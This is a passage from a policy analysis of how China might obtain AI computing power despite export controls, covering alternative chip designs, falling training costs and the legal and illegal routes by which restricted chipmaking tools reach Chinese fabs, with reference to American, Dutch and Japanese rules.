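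Groq's engineers gave the chip's area as 725 square millimetres in a 2020 conference paper, so a wafer holds about 70 chips. If half of them worked, a system that stores 70 billion weights would take about 16 wafers, and a fab that devoted 10,000 wafers a month to the design could supply about 600 of these systems a month. For a trillion-parameter model at one byte per weight, the weights alone would need about 4,350 chips, or 124 wafers, and the same fab could supply about 80 systems a month. A mixture-of-experts design would not reduce the number of chips, because it uses fewer weights for each token but must still store all of them.

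Despite those poor numbers, a government that already had 14 nm lines could serve mid-sized models this way without HBM, if it paid for the chips and electricity. Training is much less practical. Standard methods store about 16 bytes for each weight, including a high-precision copy of the weight and running averages used to update it, so even the 70-billion-weight model would need nearly 4,900 chips just to hold this data. Groq designed the chip for serving models and did not market it for training.

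### Memory bonded onto an older processor

DRAM is far denser than SRAM, so a chip with DRAM directly on top could hold much more of a model. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed such a chip in late 2025 at an industry summit in Beijing. His design would use hybrid bonding to join 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM, and software would rearrange the circuit's connections to suit each task. According to TrendForce, he argued that it could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips and would have a "fully home-grown supply chain".

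The physical reasoning is sound. Copper pads microns apart allow many more connections than solder bumps, and each signal travels a very short distance, which saves energy. A DRAM layer the size of Groq's chip would hold about 18 gigabytes at 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, the density that American rules now use to define advanced DRAM. That is nearly 80 times the 230 megabytes on Groq's chip. Four chips with such a layer could hold the 70-billion-weight model that took 576 Groq chips.

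The claim about Nvidia is harder to accept. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the design's speed as 120 trillion operations a second. If those are 16-bit operations, an H100 performs about eight times as many. Fast memory could make up for slow arithmetic when a chip runs a model for a few users, but not in training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Wei also spoke of a supercomputer capable of 10²¹ operations a second, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. That machine would need over 8 million chips running at 120 trillion operations a second each.

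Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* called the design hypothetical and found no evidence that it exists. But Chinese firms do have experience with hybrid bonding, the main technique. YMTC, China's largest maker of flash storage, uses it in mass production to join memory cells to their control circuits. In 2022, engineers from Alibaba and partner institutions presented a chip for product recommendations that bonded 25 nm DRAM to 55 nm logic. Heat would be a problem in a large accelerator, because a busy processor warms the DRAM above it and makes the memory cells lose charge faster.

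Huawei is planning a related technique called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic to imitate the density of a newer process. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip to use it in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked logic on a much more advanced process. Stacking can thus help a Chinese fab get more out of old tools, but Nvidia and TSMC can stack chips too.

Chips made on a much older process can already run a language model at low speed. *A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked Outlier-Free Large-Language-Model Accelerator* (2026) describes a 55 nm chip with resistive memory, which stores data as electrical resistance, stacked on the logic. In a system-level comparison, four chips with ordinary external memory ran Llama 2 7B at 17.8 tokens a second and 0.12 joules per token, or about 2 watts. The stacked memory totalled only 32 megabytes and held a small draft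 model, which guesses the next few tokens before the main model checks them. The system would be useful in a battery-powered device, but each chip performs at most 2.33 trillion operations a second, so matching one H100's arithmetic would take more than 800 of them.

### Computing with currents and light

Analogue chips use the laws of physics to do arithmetic. In a grid of resistive memory cells, each cell's conductance represents one number in a matrix. The chip applies a voltage to each row, and the current through each cell is the product of that voltage and the cell's conductance. The currents in each column add up by themselves. The grid therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving the matrix out of memory.

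Accuracy has always been the difficulty, because real cells drift and vary. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, found a way round this for a related problem, solving the equation Ax = b for x. Their group at Peking University used cells with eight conductance levels, or three bits, and worked in a loop:

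1. An analogue circuit with feedback produces a rough solution, good to only a few bits.
2. A second set of cells multiplies that solution by a precise copy of A, split into three-bit slices across several grids.
3. The difference from b gives the remaining error.
4. The first circuit solves for a correction, and the loop repeats.

Each pass added about three bits of precision, and a 4 × 4 problem reached 24 bits after nine passes. The largest matrix solved was 16 × 16. A commercial 40 nm fab made the memory chips, while the feedback circuit sat on a printed circuit board and a personal computer ran the experiment.

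News reports called this analogue chip an AI chip 1,000 times faster than Nvidia's. That figure comes from the team's benchmarking of what the approach could offer and, according to Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), depends on future improvements. The application the team demonstrated was separating the signals of several phones at a radio mast. Language models rely mainly on multiplying matrices, while solving matrix equations matters to AI mostly for "second-order" training methods, which developers of large models seldom use.

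A typical matrix in a 70-billion-weight model is also far larger, with 8,192 rows and columns and over 260,000 times as many entries as a 16 × 16 matrix. Storing the model's weights at eight bits each, in three-bit cells, would take about 200,000 memory chips of the size that Zuo and colleagues used. Denser chips would cut this number, but the circuits that convert between analogue and digital signals would also take up space and use power.

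Photonic chips compute with light. Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University described one called ACCEL in *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks* (2023). Light from an image passes through a patterned plate, which spreads it so that the waves reinforce and cancel one another. The brightness at each point behind the plate is then a weighted combination of the whole image. Sensors convert this light into currents, and a 180 nm analogue circuit completes the calculation.

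ACCEL reached 4.6 quadrillion operations a second, more than twice an H100's 8-bit rate, but over 99% of those operations consist of light crossing a plate whose pattern cannot change. It sorted pictures from a standard image collection into three classes with 82% accuracy. A later Tsinghua chip, Taichi, sorted handwritten characters into 1,623 categories with 92% accuracy. These results are progress in optics but are far from running a language model, which needs to store billions of adjustable weights and apply non-linear steps between its layers. Both are difficult to do with light, so a photonic accelerator would still need a lot of electronic memory and logic. If those electronics had to be advanced, the equipment controls would still restrict their production.

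### Transistors a few atoms thick

Very short silicon transistors leak current even when they are switched off. A transistor's gate can control the current more completely when the channel carrying it is made of a two-dimensional material, which is only a few atoms thick. These materials might therefore allow shorter transistors, or better ones at the same size.

Yuanjiwei, a Chinese start-up, has a pilot line for them on 200 mm wafers. It aims for a 90 nm-class process by the end of 2026, a 28 nm-class process in 2027 and the equivalent of 5 nm by 2029 without EUV, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). In July, it offered customers a design kit for 500 nm chips. The silicon industry took about 27 years to get from 500 nm to 5 nm. Yuanjiwei can reuse much of what silicon chipmakers have learned, but doing the same in three years is still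 hard to believe.

In 2025, researchers at Fudan University described in *Nature* a processor made from a two-dimensional material. It has about 5,900 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. A manufacturer also has to grow the film evenly across a wafer, attach low-resistance contacts and make both types of transistor that ordinary logic requires. Better transistors would still need fine wiring. If Yuanjiwei wants the density of a 5 nm chip as well as the performance, it will need EUV or the multi-patterning that SMIC uses, with its demands on etching and deposition.

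### Which of these the controls reach

| Hardware | Process | Main tools needed | Maturity | Do present controls reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | Immersion scanners, etching, deposition | Serves large models commercially | Yes, but not machines already installed |
| Cerebras wafers | 16 nm to 5 nm | The same, plus EUV for the newest | Trains and serves large models | Yes, though the EUV ban hardly limits memory size |
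| Wei's stacked design | 14 nm logic, 18 nm DRAM | The same as Groq's, plus DRAM tools and hybrid bonders | Proposal | Yes for logic and DRAM, only partly for bonders |
| Resistive memory stacked on logic | 55 nm | Older scanners, etching and deposition; bump bonders | Runs a small language model | Mostly not |
| Analogue resistive memory | 40 nm | Older scanners, etching and deposition | Laboratory, 16 × 16 matrices | Mostly not |
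| ACCEL | 180 nm electronics | Older scanners; optical parts | Laboratory, simple image sorting | Mostly not |
| Two-dimensional transistors | 500 nm now, 5 nm-class planned | Film growth now; fine patterning later | Pilot line | Mostly not at present |

"Mostly not" refers to the tools. A company on the Entity List would need a licence for American equipment whatever it made.

The controls cover most of the hardware that can serve large models. American rules count both 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM as advanced, although Wei calls 14 nm a mature process. American firms therefore need a licence to equip a Chinese fab to make either the logic or the memory in his chip. Chinese companies would make the chips, but his supply chain would be home-grown only in that sense, because their 14 nm and DRAM lines rely heavily on imported machines.

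The limits on finished chips also cover Groq's design. At 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, it scores 750 × 8 = 6,000, above the threshold of 4,800. The limits stop exports of the chip, but they don't stop SMIC from making a copy. SMIC has had a 14 nm process since 2019, so equipment controls could limit how fast it adds production lines and how well it keeps them running, but they came too late to prevent the first one.

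The gap in controls on bonders is more avoidable. The United States has no country-wide control on them. Two of the leading suppliers are Besi, in the Netherlands, and EV Group, in Austria, which is not part of the arrangement among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Of the candidates, stacked DRAM offers the largest improvement from tools that China can still buy.

The processes at 40 nm and above fall outside the rules because they also make chips for cars and washing machines. McGuire's proposed ban on all tools for 300 mm wafers would affect many of the fabs that use these processes, although not Yuanjiwei's 200 mm line. It would be an expensive precaution against analogue and photonic chips that have yet to run a large model. The rules define advanced logic by node or by non-planar transistors, so a chip with flat two-dimensional transistors and 28 nm features might perform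 like a much newer one and still count as ordinary.

### If powerful AI needed very few chips

All of this assumes that AI will continue to need a lot of computing power. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies AI modelled on the brain, disputes this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for human-level AI, and that their developers use vast amounts of computing power to make up for it. He expects a different algorithm to reach that level, training included, on something like one consumer gaming GPU.

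Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as a single learning algorithm simple enough for a small genome to specify. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes argues that a comparable algorithm must therefore exist for computers, and that today's relationship between computing power and ability would not apply to it. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

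Byrnes expects that gaming GPUs people already own would be enough to train the kind of AI he describes, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it. If he is right, no hardware control is a hedge, and even an immediate ban on selling any chipmaking tools to China would make no difference.

There is good reason to doubt the estimate, because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has found despite decades of work and billions of dollars, as Byrnes acknowledges. The amount of information in a brain is also a weak guide to how many operations a computer would need to acquire it, and Byrnes describes his own doubts in an earlier essay. His rough guess is that human-level AI will arrive in 5–25 years. Still, the brain runs on about 20 watts, so physical limits don't rule out his estimate.

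Finding such an algorithm might itself take many chips. Byrnes expects language models to help people find it, but not to find it by themselves. If AI systems in large data centres did find it, the country with more computing power would probably have it first, but its lead would last only as long as it kept the method secret.

A milder form of the objection doesn't depend on a new kind of AI, because the computation that existing methods need is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 216 in three years.

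The latest evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal training data. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance benchmarks, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan attributes this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, has also made models more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests rose from 130 to 140. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If each chip achieved 40% of that in training, 29,000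 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

Huawei's output for 2026, excluding chips that use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, has the computing power of about 500,000 H100s. One such training run would occupy about 6% of it, so in theory the controls have not prevented China from doing a run of that size. In practice, Ascend software has made training difficult, and Chinese companies may not have Anthropic's algorithms.

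Kaplan's figures alarmed some supporters of international limits on AI computing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, backslashN (2026) argued that unmonitored computing clusters could become dangerous sooner than such plans assume. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

A small final training run does not mean that a company needs few chips, however. Researchers have to test which of their ideas work, and those experiments also take chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model of this process by Ryan Greenblatt:

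software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

By this formula, a Chinese laboratory with as much research labour as an American rival but only 4% of its research computing power would progress at about 23% (0.04^0.45) of the rival's pace. The exponents are rough, and the laboratory could avoid much of the work by copying published or stolen methods.

Copying algorithmic improvements would help a developer less if its models were small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many such improvements bring little benefit in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger.

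Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Much of that pays for serving customers, which requires chips in proportion to use. A company that can train a good model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations still sees reasons to buy as much computing power as it can. As long as that is true, a chip shortage will slow a country's AI research and limit how many people and firms can use the results, even if it can no longer stop the country from training any particular model.

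## How restricted tools reach Chinese chipmakers

Equipment controls can keep China short of AI chips only if they keep the tools away from the fabs that make those chips. An advanced Chinese fab can get around the controls in four ways. A related company that isn't on any list can buy the tools lawfully. The fab can lawfully buy tools for making older chips and then use them to make newer ones. A seller can ship the tools through a third country. The fab can also use second-hand parts to upgrade machines it already owns. Only some of this is smuggling, and the largest known flows appear in the toolmakers' own accounts.

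### Where $38 billion of tools went

The best figures come from the US House Select Committee on the CCP, a bipartisan committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Over 11 months, it obtained data from the five leading toolmakers for 2022 to 2024 and the first part of 2025. It also searched Chinese corporate records and gave each toolmaker a chance to respond before publishing *Selling the Forges of the Future* in October 2025.

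Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five firms' products and services in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of the firms' worldwide revenue. State-owned enterprises, which the committee defined as companies with at least 50.1% ultimate state ownership, accounted for about $26 billion (69%) of that spending.

The change was sharpest at ASML. The share of its immersion scanners that went to China rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. China also took 64% of ASML's simpler dry scanners in 2024. But it accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue that year, because EUV scanners, which China cannot buy, cost far more.

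The committee called a buyer "restricted" if the buyer or a known affiliate was on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits American investment. Of these, only the Entity List imposes export licence requirements, so a sale to a restricted buyer could be legal. The table combines the committee's figures for sales to restricted buyers with McGuire's totals for China.

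| Seller | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to buyers already restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research | Over $20 billion | $0.79 billion | About 4% |
| ASML | Over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion | About 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | Over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion | About 22% |

Restricted buyers accounted for about $5 billion, or 13%, of the $38 billion in sales. The other $33 billion came from companies that were on none of the three lists when they bought. ASML and Tokyo Electron have higher shares mainly because Dutch and Japanese rules restrict fewer buyers.

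Being on the Entity List did not stop a company from buying tools either. Two toolmakers gave the committee records of 262 licence applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved 149 and denied 27, and the rest were still pending or came back without a decision. BIS approved 85% of the applications it decided. The committee thinks these were probably for tools to make older chips.

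### Sister companies outside the list

SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn are Chinese chipmakers with links to Huawei. Each was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024, but the Bureau did not put them on the Entity List until December 2024. SwaySure and Pengxinxu belong to an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen. The same company owns Pengxinwei, a fab in Huawei's network that the Bureau had listed two years earlier. According to McGuire, some of Huawei's unlisted fabs are across the street from listed ones.

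Lam Research's accounts show how quickly sales can move to companies that are not yet restricted. Buyers that were already restricted supplied 29% of Lam's Chinese revenue in 2023 and 7% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59%. The difference is the share from companies that Washington had not yet restricted but soon would, which rose from 10% (roughly $0.4 billion) to 52% (roughly $3.3 billion).

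The Select Committee suggests that Lam may have redirected sales from its restricted customers to substitute fabs, though it did not accuse Lam of breaking any law. A more innocent explanation is that these fabs were new, and new fabs buy the most equipment. Either way, restricting one group of fabs did not stop Lam's sales to the group that Washington restricted next.

In September 2025 the Bureau tried to prevent this problem with its Affiliates Rule. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If two listed firms own 30% and 20% of a fab, the rule covers the fab and any company in which the fab owns at least half.

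The United States suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. Kharon, a firm that supplies data on sanctions and export controls, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with Beijing. As of early December 2026, SMIC's listing therefore still does not automatically cover its unlisted subsidiaries.

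If the rule returns, it will cover new fabs in which SMIC holds at least a 50% stake. McGuire names sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that SMIC describes as 28 nm projects but that he believes are working on more advanced chips. However, the rule extends restrictions only from a listed company to the companies it owns. Pengxinwei does not own SwaySure, so listing Pengxinwei would not have covered SwaySure. The rule would not cover CXMT's subsidiaries either, because CXMT is not on the list. The committee wants restrictions to cover every affiliate of a listed fab, including those below the 50% threshold, but points out that Chinese companies can cooperate without ownership ties.

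### Tools bought for older chips

In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion scanners to China. Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero, while orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The NXT:1980i is a normal choice for making 28 nm chips, but a fab that buys it for that purpose can later use it to make 7 nm chips, as SMIC's process allows. The Select Committee suspects that some of these scanners went to advanced production, but it does not trace any particular machine.

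Hua Hong is China's second-largest contract chipmaker. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that its contract manufacturing subsidiary, Huali, was developing a 7 nm process and was not on the Entity List. Five months later the Commerce Department ordered several toolmakers, reportedly including Lam, Applied Materials and KLA, to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. Freifeld reported for Reuters that American officials believed these plants might make China's most sophisticated chips. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments* (2026) also says Hua Hong is seeking to follow SMIC to 7 nm.

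The department acted by letter, which lets it stop sales to a particular customer quickly, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). Writing a regulation takes much longer. But the letters came after Hua Hong had equipped fabs with foreign tools, and they do not affect machines already installed there. Officials' suspicions about what the two plants make also remain unconfirmed.

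### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million for sending ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea without licences. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* describes in unusual detail how a large toolmaker broke the rules.

Applied Materials normally built the implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and sent them straight to the customer. In spring 2020 it expected new restrictions on some Chinese buyers and began planning a "dual-build" process:

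1. Workers in Gloucester partly built the main modules of an implanter after SMIC ordered it.
2. The company shipped these modules to its South Korean subsidiary, with nearly all the parts needed to finish them.
3. Workers in South Korea completed and tested the modules.
4. The subsidiary sent them to SMIC, where they joined an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit shipped from Singapore.

On 25 September 2020 the Bureau told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to sell such equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager wrote that the company had to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. SMIC joined the Entity List in December, and the first dual-build shipment left in March 2021. By June 2022 the company had sent equipment for 54 implanters, worth $118 million. Two attempted shipments brought the total to 56 violations and $126 million.

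Applied Materials' trade staff believed that the work in South Korea had "substantially transformed" the equipment and made it foreign. That test applies in customs law but not under American export rules. BIS held that equipment begun in the United States and finished with parts sent from there was still American. BIS attributed the violations to a misunderstanding of the rules, although the company had created the process for a single customer. Applied Materials had also been applying openly for licences to ship directly from Gloucester, which a company trying to hide a customer would not usually do.

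The company had strong reasons to find a way to keep selling to SMIC. SMIC's orders for implanters were worth $112–150 million a year, and one manager warned that competitors were offering SMIC immediate delivery. SMIC also pressed for the machines because they were the bottleneck in expanding one of its Beijing fabs. These were ordinary implanters, not under country-wide control, so selling them required a licence only because SMIC was the buyer.

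Applied Materials admitted the conduct. The penalty, twice the value of the goods, was the legal maximum and the second-highest in the Bureau's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company must complete two audits and faces a three-year export ban if it fails to comply. It says the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, as Freifeld and Ward reported for Reuters.

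Applied Materials knew where every machine was going, so these sales were not smuggling in the usual sense. The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last shipment and fell on Applied Materials rather than SMIC, so it did not undo the sales.

The law firm ArentFox Schiff thinks the case raises significant questions about goods that companies assemble abroad from American components. The Bureau relied on almost everything in the South Korean assembly having come from the United States. Selling a tool that a subsidiary had actually made abroad, mostly from foreign parts, might have been legal. According to McGuire, overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were selling certain tools to listed fabs on that basis, which prompted Washington to extend its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools in December 2024. The newer rule covers production centres including South Korea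 and Malaysia.

### Second-hand parts and unofficial upgrades

Fabs can also make a permitted machine more capable after it arrives. SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older ASML immersion scanners with second-hand or unofficial wafer stages, optics, sensors and control systems, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware in *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Some of the parts come from scanners that dealers took apart outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate them.

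ASML is allowed to maintain these scanners but not to improve their performance beyond narrow limits, so the unofficial engineers can offer upgrades that its own staff cannot. Better stages and sensors improve overlay, which multi-patterning depends on. A fab could also buy a machine that the American overlay threshold permits and then try to upgrade it past that threshold.

It is hard to write a rule against these hardware upgrades. Replacing a worn stage with a slightly better one is an upgrade rather than a repair, but a customs officer may not be able to tell the better stage from an identical replacement. In December 2024 the Bureau did restrict software that could unlock settings useful for multi-patterning, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Tom's Hardware expects the hardware upgrades to improve yield and output gradually.

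### What an inspector can establish

The Bureau sends officials on end-use checks to see whether exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. In China, these checks require the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce. Former American officials say the ministry long obstructed the checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022).

A policy change in October 2022 gave Chinese companies a reason to want these checks. The Bureau would move a company from its "unverified" list to the Entity List if lack of cooperation from the company's government prevented a check within 60 days. Che reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies began contacting American officials to arrange visits. By January 2024 the Bureau had completed more than 130 checks in China under the new policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS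 Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

American inspectors can get into China, but 130 checks in 15 months is not many for all the controlled goods sold there. The Bureau took part in more than 1,500 checks worldwide in 2023 alone. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau, said that China had changed its attitude before and that he did not know how long the improvement would last.

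Even a successful visit reveals little about how a fab will use a tool. An inspector can read the serial number on a scanner and confirm that it is in the right building, but the same scanner can print 28 nm wafers on the day of the visit and 7 nm wafers the following week. To detect the change, the inspector would need the fab's production records or regular access to its wafers. American service engineers might have noticed, but the rules have kept them out of advanced fabs since 2022.

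The Select Committee proposes that toolmakers inspect their customers' fabs regularly, report exports to the Bureau and sell only to the final user. It also wants location trackers on suitable machines. A tracker could reveal that a scanner had moved from SMIC's 28 nm fab to its 7 nm fab, but not that the 28 nm fab had started making 7 nm chips. To detect that kind of change, the committee would pay whistleblowers, including people inside China.

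### Smuggling a scanner and smuggling a chip

Supporters of equipment controls often argue that tools are harder to smuggle than chips. American companies were expected to install over 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025, while ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and knows who bought each one. An AI chip also fits in a suitcase and works without help from its maker, whereas a scanner needs a prepared clean room, weeks of installation and specialised maintenance about every six months.

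Governments still struggle to track chips through third countries. In November 2026 the Bureau began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

But each tool that gets through does far more damage than a smuggled accelerator. An immersion scanner that runs half the time makes about 1.2 million exposures a year, enough for 15,000 wafers at 7 nm even if each takes 80 exposures. At the earlier estimate of 25 working Ascend 950 accelerators per wafer, one scanner could do the immersion lithography for 375,000 accelerators a year, if the fab had all the other machines it needed. A control on scanners therefore has to be much tighter than a control on chips to be as effective.

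The argument about smuggling is hard to test because the sales figures can't show exactly how much of the trade was legal. The Select Committee did not look for illegal sales, and each toolmaker told it that the company had complied with the law or had adequate procedures for doing so. Still, $33 billion of the $38 billion went to buyers that were not on any list. Applied Materials' unlicensed shipments, spread over 15 months, were worth about 0.5% of what China spent with the five toolmakers in 2022 alone.

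Smuggling may have been rare because tools are hard to smuggle, or because Chinese fabs could buy most of what they wanted. The evidence fits both explanations, and only a much stricter ban would show which matters more. Even under such a ban, complete scanners would probably be hard to smuggle, because a buyer needs so much help to install and run one. The trade in second-hand parts suggests that smuggling components would not be difficult.

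### Proposed remedies and the toolmakers' replies

The Select Committee prefers country-wide bans. It proposed the ban on all tools for 300 mm wafers that McGuire endorses, and a second ban on tools, such as the NXT:1980i, that the Bureau already treats as chokepoints but restricts only at certain fabs. Under the first ban, the Bureau would license a tool only if a Chinese company already made a comparable one in substantial quantities.

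Under a country-wide ban, no one would need to find out who owns a buyer or what it plans to make. The ban would largely close off purchases made through sister companies or supposedly for older production. It would also hurt fabs that really do make chips for cars and appliances. The committee suggests that the allies could keep servicing existing older fabs that pose no major security risk, to avoid disrupting world supplies.

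The American Enterprise Institute proposes narrower limits, based on what a scanner can do. These would cost toolmakers less than a ban on all 300 mm equipment, because less capable machines would remain on sale. However, regulators would have to base the limits on what a machine could do after an upgrade. Otherwise, unofficial engineers could upgrade a permitted machine beyond them.

Controls on components target both tool upgrades and attempts to build tools inside China. The United States already restricts parts specially designed for tools under country-wide control, and it has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List. But tools can often use parts from competing suppliers, and McGuire reports that Japanese and other allied vendors remain largely free to sell theirs. The committee wants the Bureau to ask the industry which components matter most and to revise the component list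 every year.

Buyers could respond by smuggling a machine in pieces. The American Enterprise Institute accepts this risk but considers it much harder to assemble a scanner from parts than to buy one, so it would control complete machines first. That order makes sense for new scanners, but chipmakers could still improve the ones they already have, since an upgrade may need only a stage and a few sensors.

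Some toolmakers told the Select Committee that the surge in sales to China was partly due to timing. Other customers cut their spending in 2023, so the toolmakers filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. China's share of ASML's revenue later fell from 36% in 2024 to 24% in the first quarter of 2025, which supports this explanation, but the scanners already delivered are still in China.

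ASML also said that using its immersion scanners for 3–5 nm chips would require advanced etching and deposition machines, and that the yield would probably be "economically unjustifiable". This is a good argument for a commercial chipmaker but a weaker one for a state that wants domestic AI chips at almost any price, and it does not apply to 7 nm chips, which SMIC already sells.

The most concrete commercial objection, found in Applied Materials' internal messages, is that a customer lost to a foreign rival may never come back. The committee's figures partly support this. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to already restricted buyers fell by 56%, while those of ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. But this is an argument only against unilateral American controls. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all blocked the same sales, none of the five firms could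 make them, although Chinese toolmakers might.

On lost revenue, the committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who said in 2022 that excluding China would not change the company's prospects for 2030 "that much", because chipmakers would build the fabs elsewhere. He said this before China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales rose from 26% to 70%, so losing China would now require a larger adjustment.

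## The agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

An American ban on selling a tool to a Chinese fab achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese firm can lawfully sell a similar one. The United States published its broad rules in October 2022, before either ally had agreed to match them, and then pressed both governments to follow. The three countries reached an understanding in late January 2023. For years, China had bought over 60% of its imported chipmaking equipment from them, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet.

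The understanding was informal. The three governments published no joint text, and each wrote its own rules. A former Biden administration official told the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed only "under significant duress", because Washington could have used its powers over foreign-made goods instead. Their *Hard Then, Harder Now* compares today's controls with those of the Cold War.

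### Japan's 23 kinds of equipment

Japan's trade ministry published draft export rules on 31 March 2023, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023). It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. The rules cover 23 kinds of equipment. *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (IEA, 2024) divides these by process step: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The rules also cover software designed for these tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). Processors and memory both need deposition and etching, so this list is a better hedge than one limited to lithography would be.

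Japan's rules do not name China and apply "regardless of destination", according to the introduction to CSIS's translation, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. However, exports to China need individual permission, while 42 countries and regions get a simpler licensing process, as Jiji Press reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023).

The Japanese government said that its controls differed from the American measures and that it was not aligning itself with them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. One difference is that Japan does not restrict re-exports. If a Japanese firm exports a machine under licence, the buyer can send it on to another country without further approval from Japan.

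### The Dutch licence rules

The Dutch government told parliament of its plans on 8 March 2023, published the rule in the government gazette on 30 June and brought it into force on 1 September. The rule, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), uses the same test for immersion scanners as the American rules, including the overlay threshold of 1.50 nm. It also covers some deposition machines, the thin films that protect EUV masks from dust, and the software, know-how and specially designed parts for listed equipment. The government expected 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that.

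The explanatory note gives military reasons for the rule. Chips with an advanced architecture can go into weapons, so the government wants to know who will use a machine, and for what, before it is exported. The note mentions neither China nor AI. A rule with this purpose meets the hedge argument's requirement that controls not depend on officials knowing which AI chip will matter.

The Netherlands has since changed the list three times:

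- **September 2024.** Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) added immersion scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. These include ASML's NXT:1980 series, which can make 7 nm chips.
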